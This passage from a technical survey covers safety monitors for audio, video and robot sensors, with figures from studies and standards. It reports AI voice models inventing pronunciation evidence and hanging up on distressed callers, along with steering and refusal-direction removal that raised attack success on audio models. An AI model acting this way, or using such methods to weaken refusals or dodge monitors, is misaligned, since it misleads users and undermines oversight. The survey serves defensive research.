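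OpenAI also trains some of its models not to do part of this task. GPT-4o correctly refused to identify people by voice in 98% of test cases, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). If OpenAI's GPT-Audio, another of the rivals, behaves similarly, the benchmark marks it wrong for following a privacy rule. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-Audio refused all 924 requests to say whether a speaker was over 13, but could not rule out that a technical fault had kept the audio from reaching the model.

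Still, part of the gap is probably real. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial voice systems on computer-generated speech in which older-sounding voices read lines written for a young child. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 estimated a child's age in all 40 runs, apparently from the words rather than the voice. In a simulated emergency callback, all four systems hung up on a crying caller who insisted nothing was wrong, although three reliably detected the distress when asked. VoxSafeBench found the same failure to act on detected cues. A separate detector avoids this problem because its score goes directly into a rule.

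AudioGuard's separate scores for sound and content are inconsistent, so they don't reliably show how much each detector contributes. The table compares them with the main results. ElevenLabs sells voice generation tools, and the clips named after it come from attempts to misuse such tools.

| Clips and measure | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, content only | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.846 |
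| Speech, sound only | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| Speech, both correct | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| ElevenLabs, content only | 0.959 | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| ElevenLabs, sound only | 0.790 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| ElevenLabs, both correct | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| No speech, sound only | 0.875 | 0.573 | 0.452 |
| No speech, main result | 0.876 | 0.749 | 0.720 |

On the ElevenLabs clips, AudioGuard scores 0.890 for getting both labels right but 0.790 for getting the sound label right. If those descriptions are accurate, at least one score is wrong, because a system can't get both labels right more often than it gets one of them right. The 0.790 may be a misprint for 0.890, since the sound-only and joint scores are identical for the other five systems on those clips and for all six systems on the speech clips.

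But those identical scores are suspicious too, because they would mean that no system ever recognised the voice but misjudged the words. One rival, Audio Flamingo 3, judged the content correctly on only 52.3% of the speech clips, so it is hard to believe that it did so on every clip where it got the voice right. More likely, the "sound-only" scores are mislabelled joint scores.

For clips without speech, only the sound label counts, so the two measures should match, but Gemini 3 scores 0.573 on one and 0.749 on the other. AudioGuard's scores nearly match in the tables, though the paper's text gives 0.815 instead of 0.875.

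AudioGuard's joint scores are the safer figures to use because they are the same in three separate tables. The sound-only scores don't measure how much SoundGuard contributes. A better test would give competing systems the same list of voices and sounds, train a simple head on the same labels for comparison, and report false alarms separately for each cue.

The accuracy also depends on the thresholds. AudioGuard averages 0.866 on the team's benchmark with every threshold at 0.5, but only 0.358 at 0.1 and 0.404 at 0.9. An operator who uses the system in a new setting would need local recordings to retune the thresholds.

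### Roblox: learning from a text filter

The gaming platform Roblox handles millions of minutes of voice chat a day. When it began building a detector for harmful speech, it had almost no labelled recordings, and collecting enough would have taken years. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes how the company labelled its training audio automatically. Software split the chat at silences, transcribed each piece and ran Roblox's text filter on the transcript, and the filter's output became the label for the audio. Human moderators labelled only the smaller set of clips that Roblox used to test the detector.

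Although that process already produces verdicts, Roblox trained an audio model because transcribing all voice chat would have been too slow and expensive. The smallest version of its model needed 50 milliseconds of computing time for each second of sound, whereas AudioGuard takes about 1.4 seconds per clip.

The resulting detector takes in the waveform, but it learned to predict the label a text filter would give. If someone made a threat with harmless words, the filter labelled the clip harmless, and the audio model learned from that label. Roblox acknowledges in *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) that labels made this way miss some of the nuances of voice chat, so it added a second round of training on clips labelled by people.

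Roblox also kept using its old labels after its policy changed. It gave the old policy a separate head, so the shared part of the network could still learn from recordings labeled under that policy without affecting the verdicts under the new one.

Roblox used 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours of human-labelled speech to build the third public version of its voice safety classifier, according to *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). The model covers 30 languages and eight kinds of violation. At a 1% false alarm rate, it catches 61% of violations, with each language weighted by its share of Roblox voice chat.

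The average doesn't show how much recall varies by language. In the model's documentation, Roblox reports recall of 75.2% for Polish, 67.9% for English and 29.5% for Czech, so Czech-speaking children get much less protection than Polish-speaking ones. The evaluation also omits "disruptive audio", which is probably the category that depends least on words.

Precision was 94.9% for Polish and 68.5% for English, but these figures are harder to compare because they imply that about 20% of the Polish test clips contained violations, against about 3% of the English ones. If only one in 200 English clips in live chat broke the rules, the same detector's precision would be about 25%. Roblox wrote in 2024 that it used conservative thresholds in live chat. A second model decides the consequences, which start with a warning.

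After Roblox launched the first version and began notifying offenders, US users' abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than half. That is encouraging, but users report only some abuse, and other safety changes at Roblox may have contributed to the drop.

### OpenAI: checking for one approved voice

OpenAI had an easier detection problem with GPT-4o, which in rare cases during testing unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI trained a classifier to check whether the output still matched the chosen preset voice, so it didn't have to collect examples of every voice the model might copy. The classifier runs while the model is speaking and cuts off the output if the voice changes.

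In OpenAI's tests, it caught every meaningful deviation, with a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. Such high scores are plausible because there is only one right answer, which OpenAI chose in advance. To detect harmful content, OpenAI ran its text moderation system on transcripts.

OpenAI's newer voice models listen and speak at the same time. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), checks run on both sides of the conversation as it happens. The checks can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Testers tried childlike voices and impersonation, among other things. The card gives no recall or false alarm rate for the live checks, so outsiders can't compare them with Roblox's detector.

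People trying to evade an audio monitor can disguise their voices or alter the recording, so the monitor's error rate for them is likely to be higher than the rate measured on ordinary speech.

### Who decides that a tone is threatening

A detector for threatening voices learns the judgement of the people who labelled its training examples, and other listeners may hear the same voice differently. This is less of a problem for gunshots, because most people agree on what counts as one.

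In *ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), four people labeled each of about 52,000 Mandarin clips, and a fifth broke ties. *ToxicTone* defines a threatening tone as one that intimidates the target and causes fear, so annotators had to imagine how someone else would feel. Only about 560 clips received that label, compared with almost 8,000 that contained specific offensive words.

Threatening tones may not be that rare. To save labour, the team first ran a text classifier on 770,000 transcribed clips and kept only those with very toxic words, so a quiet threat in polite language probably never reached a human listener. This filtering may also explain why the best threat detector in their tests used only the transcript, since the team had chosen the clips by their words.

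Guidelines for annotators involve choices too. *MuTox* (2024), a multilingual dataset, calls its list of what counts as toxic arbitrary. It asks annotators whether the toxicity comes from, among other things, an aggressive tone or a raised voice. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) relabelled 1,954 of MuTox's English and Spanish clips. Three researchers on the project labelled the clips in each language, and initially all three agreed on only 66%. They couldn't tell whether one obscene insult was a joke, or whether a speaker was using a racial slur as an insult or reclaiming it.

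Annotators disagree partly because the clips last only two to eight seconds. Agreement is higher in *DeToxy* (2021), an English dataset, which reports 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AudioSafetyBench avoids disagreement by keeping only clips on which all three annotators agreed. This gives cleaner labels but removes the cases that moderators would find hardest, so accuracy on the benchmark may overstate accuracy on real conversations.

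Audio helps classifiers with some ambiguous speech. In tests by Bell and colleagues, one classifier with access to audio raised no false alarms on clips that annotators couldn't label conclusively, while a transcript-only version raised some. However, the version with audio had the lowest overall F1 of the four systems.

Adding annotators won't correct a bias they share. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites evidence that older listeners are worse at recognising anger and sadness in a voice, and that listeners' biases affect how clear they find a foreign accent. Machine labels have similar problems. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a popular emotion classifier wrongly found anger in 25% of tweets in General American English and 60% of those in African American English. The study covers only text, but a developer who labels audio by running such a classifier on transcripts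 would train the same bias into the audio detector.

### Mistaking a speaker's age or accent

A rule about children's voices fails when the detector mistakes a child for an adult. Stewart and colleagues tested general-purpose audio models on children aged 5 to 11. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of answers, depending on the model and the recordings. Repeated attempts increased the chance that a child would pass as over 13 at least once. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in 6.1% of answers, but 67.9% of the children passed at least once in 27 attempts each.

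Models judged children's ages much better from audio than from text. Given transcripts of 8- to 11-year-olds speaking, Gemini and GPT-4o each judged more than half of the children to be over 13. With 30-second recordings of the same speech, the error rates fell to 11.6% for Gemini and 2.5% for GPT-4o. All the speakers were children, so these tests didn't measure how often the models mistake adults for children.

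One of the worst errors came from a software library that encoded the recordings twice, so Gemini received unreadable data. Gemini still gave confident answers, estimating an average age of 36.8 for children whose average age was 7.4, and the system showed no warning. Testing the model alone would have missed the fault, which is why Stewart and colleagues recommend testing the whole path from recording to answer.

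Dedicated age classifiers can do better than general models. But AudioSafetyBench uses synthetic children's voices, so AudioGuard's results don't establish how well it would recognise real children's voices.

Accents cause similar errors. Bartelds and colleagues found that when the script described one country and the speaker's accent came from another, GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most one of 15 runs per speaker. It sometimes justified the wrong answer by citing pronunciation features that were not in the recording.

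### The privacy cost of listening for speaker traits

A monitor has to analyse every user's voice to find the children, and the same analysis can reveal much more than age. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio models with personal questions about speakers in more than 22,000 real recordings. The nine open models identified gender correctly 92.9% of the time on average and almost never refused. One of them classified income correctly in 61.2% of cases. Refusals varied widely, and GPT-4o-Audio declined every question about weight.

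A recording may also capture people who never agreed to use the service. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists background speakers and nearby conversations among the privacy risks. Filtering out the speech is not enough to protect these people, because classifiers in *FeatureSense* (2025) could still recover age, gender and ethnicity from audio that existing privacy filters had processed.

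AudioGuard's encoder is designed to tell speakers apart, so its embedding of a child's voice is close to a voiceprint. Its head is trained to name thousands of public figures, a kind of identification that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse. A service that wants to stop the cloning of public figures' voices needs some way to recognise them, but the same tool could identify a politician in a private recording.

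Under US children's privacy law, a stored speaker embedding may count as a biometric identifier while a bare score such as "child voice: 0.9" does not. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which most companies had to follow by April 2026, expanded the definition of children's personal information to include biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise an individual. InfoLawGroup's *Little Data, Big Requirements* notes that voiceprints are among the listed examples. But the FTC chose not to include "data derived from voice data" in that definition, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

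An operator could reduce the risk by deleting the recording and the embedding and keeping only the score. But a wrongly flagged user would then have no recording to support an appeal, and the operator could not check the detector's result against the audio.

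## Defining harm by examples and by similarity between embeddings

Roblox used 29,000 hours of human-labelled speech to build its voice detector. When a new kind of harmful video starts to spread, nobody has a collection like that, and there may not be a rule against it yet. But moderators usually have a few of the videos, and a monitor can flag anything similar enough to one of them without needing a definition of the harm. How well this works depends on how similarity is defined.

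### Hash matching finds copies

The strictest test of similarity is whether an upload is a copy of a known file. A hash function turns each file into a short code, and the platform looks that code up in a database of codes for known illegal files. *Separating fact from fiction on the technology* (Sexton, 2026) compares this to how antivirus software recognises known malware. Sexton is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet.

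With an exact hash, changing one pixel changes the whole code. Perceptual hashes, such as PhotoDNA, tolerate small edits. One common type reduces an image to 64 bits that describe its coarse layout, then counts how many bits differ between two images. *MONET* (2026) used this method to remove duplicates from an image dataset and reports that it still matches images after resizing and mild compression, but not after flips, crops or colour shifts. Allowing more bits to differ catches more altered copies, but it also matches unrelated images with a similar layout, some of which differed by only one bit.

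A newly made abuse image has no code in the database, so hash matching misses it. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, therefore treats known and new material as separate problems. The final version of its *Statement* (2025), published in November 2026, recommends that more services use hash matching and that certain services also use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images.

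### TikTok's retrieval system

TikTok compares embeddings instead of hashes, so two videos can match even if they share no frames. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as a fast way to respond to harmful trends that the platform's classifiers weren't trained on. The system can handle a new trend within a day, whereas updating a classifier takes five days on average.

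The process starts with seed videos, which are examples of the trend. Moderators who spot a trend in user reports can upload seeds, and software can suggest others because videos from one trend tend to form a dense cluster of embeddings. The team also checks how seeds have performed. If 45 of the 50 videos a seed retrieved last week belonged to the trend, its precision was 0.9, and the system uses that figure as its estimate for next week.

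An embedding model then turns the seeds and all newly published videos into vectors. The score of a new video *x* is its cosine similarity to the closest seed:

score(*x*) = the largest value of cos(*z*ₓ, *z*ₛ) over all seeds *s*

Here *z* is a video's embedding. Because only the closest seed counts, one set of seeds can cover several versions of a trend that look quite different, but one badly chosen seed can also cause many false alarms.

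Depending on the score, the system may flag the video for review, restrict it or escalate the case. It keeps checking how many of the top matches are correct and adjusts the seeds and thresholds accordingly. AnySafe applies the same idea to robots, using a picture of a failure as the seed.

### Training the encoder to group videos by risk

Liang and colleagues trained the embedding model on 430 million videos. Of these, 230 million had detailed labels, including "risk titles" that name specific risks. The training method, supervised contrastive learning, pulls the embeddings of videos with the same label together and pushes all others apart.

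Each training batch contains *N* videos in two altered versions each, which makes 2*N* items. For an item *i*, let *P*(*i*) be the set of other items with the same label, and |*P*(*i*)| the size of that set. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

*L* = Σᵢ (−1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σₚ ln [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₐ / τ) ]

where *p* runs over *P*(*i*) and *a* runs over every item except *i* itself. If all the vectors have length 1, the products *z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ are cosine similarities. The fraction is close to 1 when *i* is much more similar to its partner *p* than to anything else in the batch, and the pair then adds almost nothing to the loss. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much the closest rivals matter.

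Suppose τ is 0.1, and a video has a similarity of 0.8 to its one partner and 0.6 to its one rival, which has a different label. The fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶), or 0.88, which gives a loss of 0.13. If the rival's similarity were 0.9, the fraction would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. The loss is therefore largest for videos that look alike but have different labels, so the network has to learn what distinguishes them.

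The system therefore still depends on words. Operators can act on a new trend without labelling a new training set, but people had already sorted 230 million videos under named risks, and those names determined which differences the network learned. If a trend's harm depends on a distinction that no earlier label made, the network may give its harmful and harmless versions almost the same embedding.

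To find out how much the training method matters, the team trained four models on the same dataset and tested them on four moderation tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct videos among the top 200 matches.

| Training method | Uses risk labels | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive learning | Yes | 86.8 | 89.4 | 83.3 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier | Yes | 83.1 | 86.8 | 82.5 | 67.9 |
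| MoCo v3 | No | 74.8 | 81.9 | 76.2 | 65.4 |
| CLIP | No | 39.0 | 56.4 | 17.4 | 9.1 |

CLIP learns by matching images with the text that accompanies them, and MoCo by matching altered versions of the same image. Neither method teaches a model which differences matter for safety. A cooking video and a threat may both show a person holding a knife in a kitchen, and a model that has learned only what things look like can correctly place them close together. Liang and colleagues say they use risk labels for this reason.

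However, the lack of labels can't fully explain CLIP's poor results, because MoCo also had no risk labels and averaged 75% across the four tasks, compared with 30% for CLIP. The two methods that used labels averaged 80% and 82%, so most of their gain over MoCo seems to come from the labels rather than the contrastive loss.

### A harmless video in the wrong setting

An invented example shows how similarity can go wrong. Suppose a platform wants to catch videos of people climbing on moving trains, and each embedding has just three numbers, which measure how prominent the railway is, how much climbing on a vehicle the video shows, and how dark the picture is. Few entries in real embeddings have such a clear meaning.

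The platform has two seeds. Seed A, filmed by day, is (4, 3, 0), and seed B, filmed at night, is (4, 2, 4). The alarm threshold is 0.8.

| New video | Embedding | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing on a train | (2, 2, 1) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Rail enthusiast filming a night train | (4, 0, 3) | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Climbing on a bus at dusk | (0, 4, 3) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

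The enthusiast's video contains no climbing, but the system flags it because it shares a railway and darkness with seed B. The system misses the dangerous stunt on the bus because the setting is different. Changing the threshold can't separate the first two videos, since they have the same score.

Removing seed B would lower the enthusiast's score to 0.64, and the first video would still score 0.93. But the system would then miss other night-time videos of the trend, because even an exact copy of seed B would score only 0.73 against seed A.

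Better training could solve the problem by making the setting matter less. If the railway and darkness entries shrink to a quarter of their size, the enthusiast's score falls to 0.57, while the train and bus climbers score 0.99 and 0.93. Risk labels are meant to produce this effect, but they help only if the training data included harmless railway videos or examples of a similar distinction in other settings.

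### How well retrieval worked

Liang and colleagues compared the retrieval system with a classifier on 25 trends that neither had seen in training. Each trend had between 200 and 20,000 videos, and the team used 5% of each trend's videos as seeds. One of their measures was PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the fraction of test videos that are harmful.

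The retrieval system reached a PR-AUC of 0.96 and an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.35 and 0.85 for the classifier. A version that used pictures but no text reached a PR-AUC of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.96.

The classifier had no examples of the new trends, while the retrieval system had seeds from every one. This comparison is realistic for the first day of a trend, but it doesn't show which method would do better with the same examples. And 5% can be a lot of seeds, since it is 1,000 videos for the largest trend.

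The test may also have been too easy, because the team chose the harmless videos at random. Most random videos look nothing like people climbing on trains, and few would be as hard to rule out as the rail enthusiast's.

The team also checked 486 videos from three trends on the live platform. The retrieval system caught 478 and the classifier caught seven. For each trend, recall was above 95% for retrieval and below 3% for the classifier. Liang and colleagues don't report precision for these trends, so how many harmless videos the retrieval system flagged is unknown. Adding retrieval increased moderation actions across the platform by 10.3% without a significant change in other key metrics, which the paper doesn't name.

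TikTok has since used similarity to decide which videos need a closer look. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which retrieval filters out 97.5% of videos and a multimodal language model judges the rest. Adding the model improved the precision of the whole system by 19%. Running the system costs 1.5% as much as using the model on every video.

In the railway example, the language model could clear the enthusiast's video, but it would never receive the video of the stunt on the bus. As with AudioGuard's two-part rules, the whole system misses harmful content if either stage does. *Filter-And-Refine* acknowledges that the filter can miss harmful videos, but its offline test can't measure these misses because all 50,000 test videos had already passed through the filter.

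### Reusing labels from text

Researchers can find seed examples only for harms that someone has already seen in the same kind of signal. For text, they already have large collections of labelled harmful requests. If a model gives a spoken request and its transcript nearly the same internal vector, a classifier trained on the labelled text could work on speech too.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, look for the layers of a model where such vectors are most alike. They take *N* matched pairs, such as English sentences and their translations, or recordings and their transcripts. For each layer they calculate a universality score:

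*U* = average cos(*e*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ) − average cos(*e*ᵢ, *l*ⱼ), with *i* ≠ *j*

The first average covers matching pairs and the second covers mismatched ones. The subtraction is needed because a layer may give all inputs similar vectors. If matching pairs average 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.94, *U* is only 0.01, and the high similarity has almost nothing to do with meaning. A layer with averages of 0.80 and 0.30 has a *U* of 0.50 and is much more useful.

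The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 for languages, layer 22 of 28 for images and layer 21 of 32 for speech, each in a different model. Verma and colleagues then trained a small neural network classifier on the activations from the best layer, averaged over the tokens in the prompt. On four text tests, the classifier was 73.4% accurate using activations from layer 57 but only 59.1% using those from the last layer. Like other probes, it adds very little computing time.

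| Input | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest test result |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual text | 86.4% | 68.7%, 94.6% |
| English prompts translated into languages and ciphers absent from training | 81.9% | 71.4%, 86.7% |
| Images with a written question | 95.4% | 89.0%, 100% |
| Images of disguised text | 79.8% | 0.4%, 100% |
| Speech | 93.1% | 82.0%, 98.9% |

The 0.4% result came from images of base64-encoded text. Verma and colleagues point out that the classifier may fail when the underlying model can't interpret its input.

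These results are weaker evidence of transfer between modalities than they appear to be, because the team trained a separate classifier for each modality. It trained the image classifier on about 3,500 images paired with questions, and the speech classifier on labelled text converted to synthetic speech. Converting the text is an easy way to reuse its labels, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained on written prompts would work on recordings. The team tested transfer to a new kind of input only with languages and ciphers that were absent from training.

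Most of the test sets also seem to contain only harmful prompts, since another detector that flagged almost nothing scored close to 0% on them. Like VoxSafeBench's questions about children's voices, such sets measure recall but not false alarms. Six of the test sets exist as both text and speech, and only one of those seems to include harmless prompts. On that set, OmniGuard was 93.2% accurate on English text and 82.0% on speech.

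*SafeNexus* (2026) offers more direct evidence that safety training can carry over to a new modality. The method adjusts neurons involved in safety across text, images and audio. It also made video-based attacks less successful, even though the training data contained no video. But the method changes how the model responds, and a separate monitor might not benefit in the same way.

### The gap between speech and text

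How closely speech and text align depends on the model. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian et al., 2026) compared activations for the same questions in spoken and written form. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the two were clearly similar in the middle layers. In LLaMA-Omni, which OmniGuard uses for speech, the similarity was broad and less specific to particular layers. Qwen2-Audio showed no clear region of similarity.

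The connector, which links the audio encoder to the language model, may explain some of these differences. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), the connector in Audio Flamingo 3 places speech far from the region where the model learned to refuse harmful text, while the one in Qwen2.5-Omni places speech closer to that region.

Even similar activations don't guarantee the same behaviour. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni correctly answered 72.7% of the questions on a reasoning benchmark when they were given as text, but only 59.9% when they were given as speech.

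Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, had problems with speech when they tried to make audio models refuse harmful requests. They used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, turning "How can I make a fake bank statement?" into a question about obtaining an official one, and converted both to speech. They then calculated the vector from the average harmful recording to the average harmless one.

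Adding that vector raised the share of successful attacks from 51.6% to 84.0% on Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 72.4% on Kimi-Audio. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent speech. Harmful and harmless text overlap in the early layers and separate later, whereas harmful and harmless speech are separate in every layer. They argue that this leaves no usable path between harmful and harmless speech.

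A simpler explanation may be that making a harmful request look harmless to the model removes its reason to refuse. But the team also tried a vector pointing from harmful recordings the model had answered to those it had refused, which should have avoided this problem. On Qwen2-Audio, that vector raised the success rate even further, to 90.8%.

SARSteer did reduce attack success with a vector derived from text. It added the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the spoken requests, measured how the activations changed, and removed the part of the change that overlapped with the main patterns in harmless requests. Steering with the rest lowered attack success to 10.8% on Qwen2-Audio and 10.0% on Kimi-Audio. The paper is evidence against some speech-derived steering vectors, but not against using text to make audio models safer. It doesn't test a vector calculated from written requests alone,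 because the inputs for both sets of activations included the recordings.

Foo and Lee (2026) ran that test on Qwen2.5-Omni in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They calculated the direction from harmless to harmful prompts using text alone, then removed it from the model's activations while the model processed speech. The resulting drop in the model's tendency to refuse was 99% as large as when they removed the direction calculated from speech. In the reverse test, while the model processed text, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76.

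All the recordings were synthetic readings of written prompts, so the model may have relied on something like an internal transcript. The result doesn't show that text labels would help a monitor detect a scream or a threatening tone.

Detecting harm from activations is also less demanding than steering with them, because a detector only has to tell harmful and harmless inputs apart. The separation that Lin and colleagues found in speech could therefore be an advantage. Foo and Lee measured an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every layer they tested in Qwen2.5-Omni's language model. But their harmless prompts followed templates and the harmful ones did not, which probably made the two easier to tell apart.

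Harmless look-alikes are a problem for transferred classifiers, as they are for video retrieval. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on one language model ranked prompts about as well on its successors, even though the direction associated with harm had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) finds that probes trained only on English transfer less well to lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones. A developer who reuses text labels for speech therefore still needs harmless recordings, including close look-alikes, to set the threshold and measure false alarms.

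## Physical limits, formal rules and anomaly detection for sensor data

Readings from a force sensor on a robot's wrist have physical units, unlike the entries of an embedding. An engineer can look up how many newtons hurt a person's hand and set an alarm below that number. The alarm needs no encoder or labelled examples, which helps because force readings have no transcript from which a developer could take labels.

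### How much force a person can take

The most detailed limits of this kind apply to collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence. Many of these limits come from pain experiments. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the main study, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and steadily increased the force until it hurt. DGUV, the German organisation for workplace accident insurance, paid for the study. Researchers measure pain partly because accurate data on mild injuries don't exist and are hard to collect from volunteers.

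Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons (N), about the force needed to hold up six kilograms, but a tenth of participants felt pain at 35 N or less and another tenth only at 102 N or more. The chewing muscle was more sensitive, with a median of 15 N. The 12,047 measurements caused only 16 bruises, so DGUV considers pain thresholds a safe limit for clamping in healthy people, but it warns against applying them to people who are ill.

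In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for 29 body regions in ISO/TS 15066. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists three of them, along with the stiffness and mass that the document assigns to each region.

| Body region | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
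| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |

The limit for the face is more than four times the force at which the median participant's chewing muscle began to hurt. One reason is probably that the study used a small probe, and the same force hurts less when spread over a larger area. ISO therefore also sets pressure limits, which matter most for sharp edges. The force limits also draw on older recommendations that aimed to keep the risk of minor injury low.

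Most of the limits were provisional because ISO had no complete set of verified values when it published them, according to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that has run three follow-up studies.

### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

A sensor reads 140 N only after the robot has hit someone, so engineers work backwards from that force to a maximum speed for the robot before contact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reconstructs the calculation, which treats the robot as a mass *m*ᵣ that runs into a body part of mass *m*ₕ, with a spring of stiffness *k* between them to represent soft tissue.

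When the spring is most compressed, the two masses move at the same speed. The energy stored in the spring is then

½ × *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) × *v*²

where *v* is the robot's speed before impact. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*² / 2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

*v* = (*F* / √*k*) × √(1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 generally allows at least twice the force it allows for longer ones, so the limit is 280 N for both the hand and the chest. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the formula permits 1.36 metres per second towards a hand and 0.63 towards a chest. The hand's speed limit is higher because the hand is light, so the impact pushes it away before the tissue compresses far. If the hand is trapped against a table, it cannot move away, and the permitted speed falls to 0.32 metres per second.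 Zanella and colleagues recommend this stricter calculation wherever the robot could trap someone, although ISO/TS 15066 doesn't include it.

The calculated speed limit is only as accurate as the estimate of each mass. ISO's simplified formula estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its payload. This estimate is often too high, which makes the speed limit stricter than necessary, but in some arm positions it is too low, and the robot is then allowed to move too fast. Contact area matters as much as mass. When pressure sets the limit, increasing the contact area from one to two square centimetres doubles the permitted speed. A robot that puts down a sponge and picks up a screwdriver therefore needs a lower speed limit, but a monitor that measures only force and speed cannot detect the change.

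### What ISO 10218 has required since 2025

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated these limits. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new versions line by line. The limits for the 29 body regions are unchanged. They are in an annex that is formally advisory, although the binding text refers to it.

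The new obligations fall mainly on the integrator, the company that installs the robot in a workplace. The integrator must work out which body parts the robot could touch or clamp, and assess the face and head separately. It must then measure the forces and pressures of those contacts with special instruments, and record the masses and contact areas in the manual. The revised standard also no longer classes robots themselves as collaborative, only particular applications of them, so the integrator must reassess an arm when it gets a new tool.

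A company can also avoid contact by making the robot slow down or stop as a person approaches. The minimum distance depends on the person's speed and the robot's reaction time, and the formula for it is now binding. Hartmann and colleagues expect this approach to remain the better choice for fast robots, because the contact limits would slow them too much.

The EU listed the standard under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. Robots that comply with it are now presumed to meet the directive's essential safety requirements, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

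### Humanoids have no finished standard

ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and service robots that deal with the public. Its usual safeguard is to stop the robot, which is generally safest for an arm bolted to the floor. But a humanoid has to balance, and if it loses power it may fall on the person the monitor was meant to protect.

ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. The draft had reached committee consultation by mid-2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to completion in mid-2028. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

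Home robots fall under ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots that ISO is now updating after 12 years. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's complaint that the proposed update sets no limits or test methods. A home monitor built to that update would have a list of hazards but no numerical limits to check sensor readings against.

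Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that manufacturers will ship about 82,000 humanoid robots in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. In September, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

China is planning mandatory rules. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a week of public comment on proposals for nine national standards, including ones for the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes another proposed standard, which covers ethics. That standard would require a humanoid to remind people that it is a robot, avoid encouraging emotional dependence, and get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. An unwanted hug can be well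 within every limit on force and pressure, so those limits alone would not prevent it.

### Rules about what happens over time

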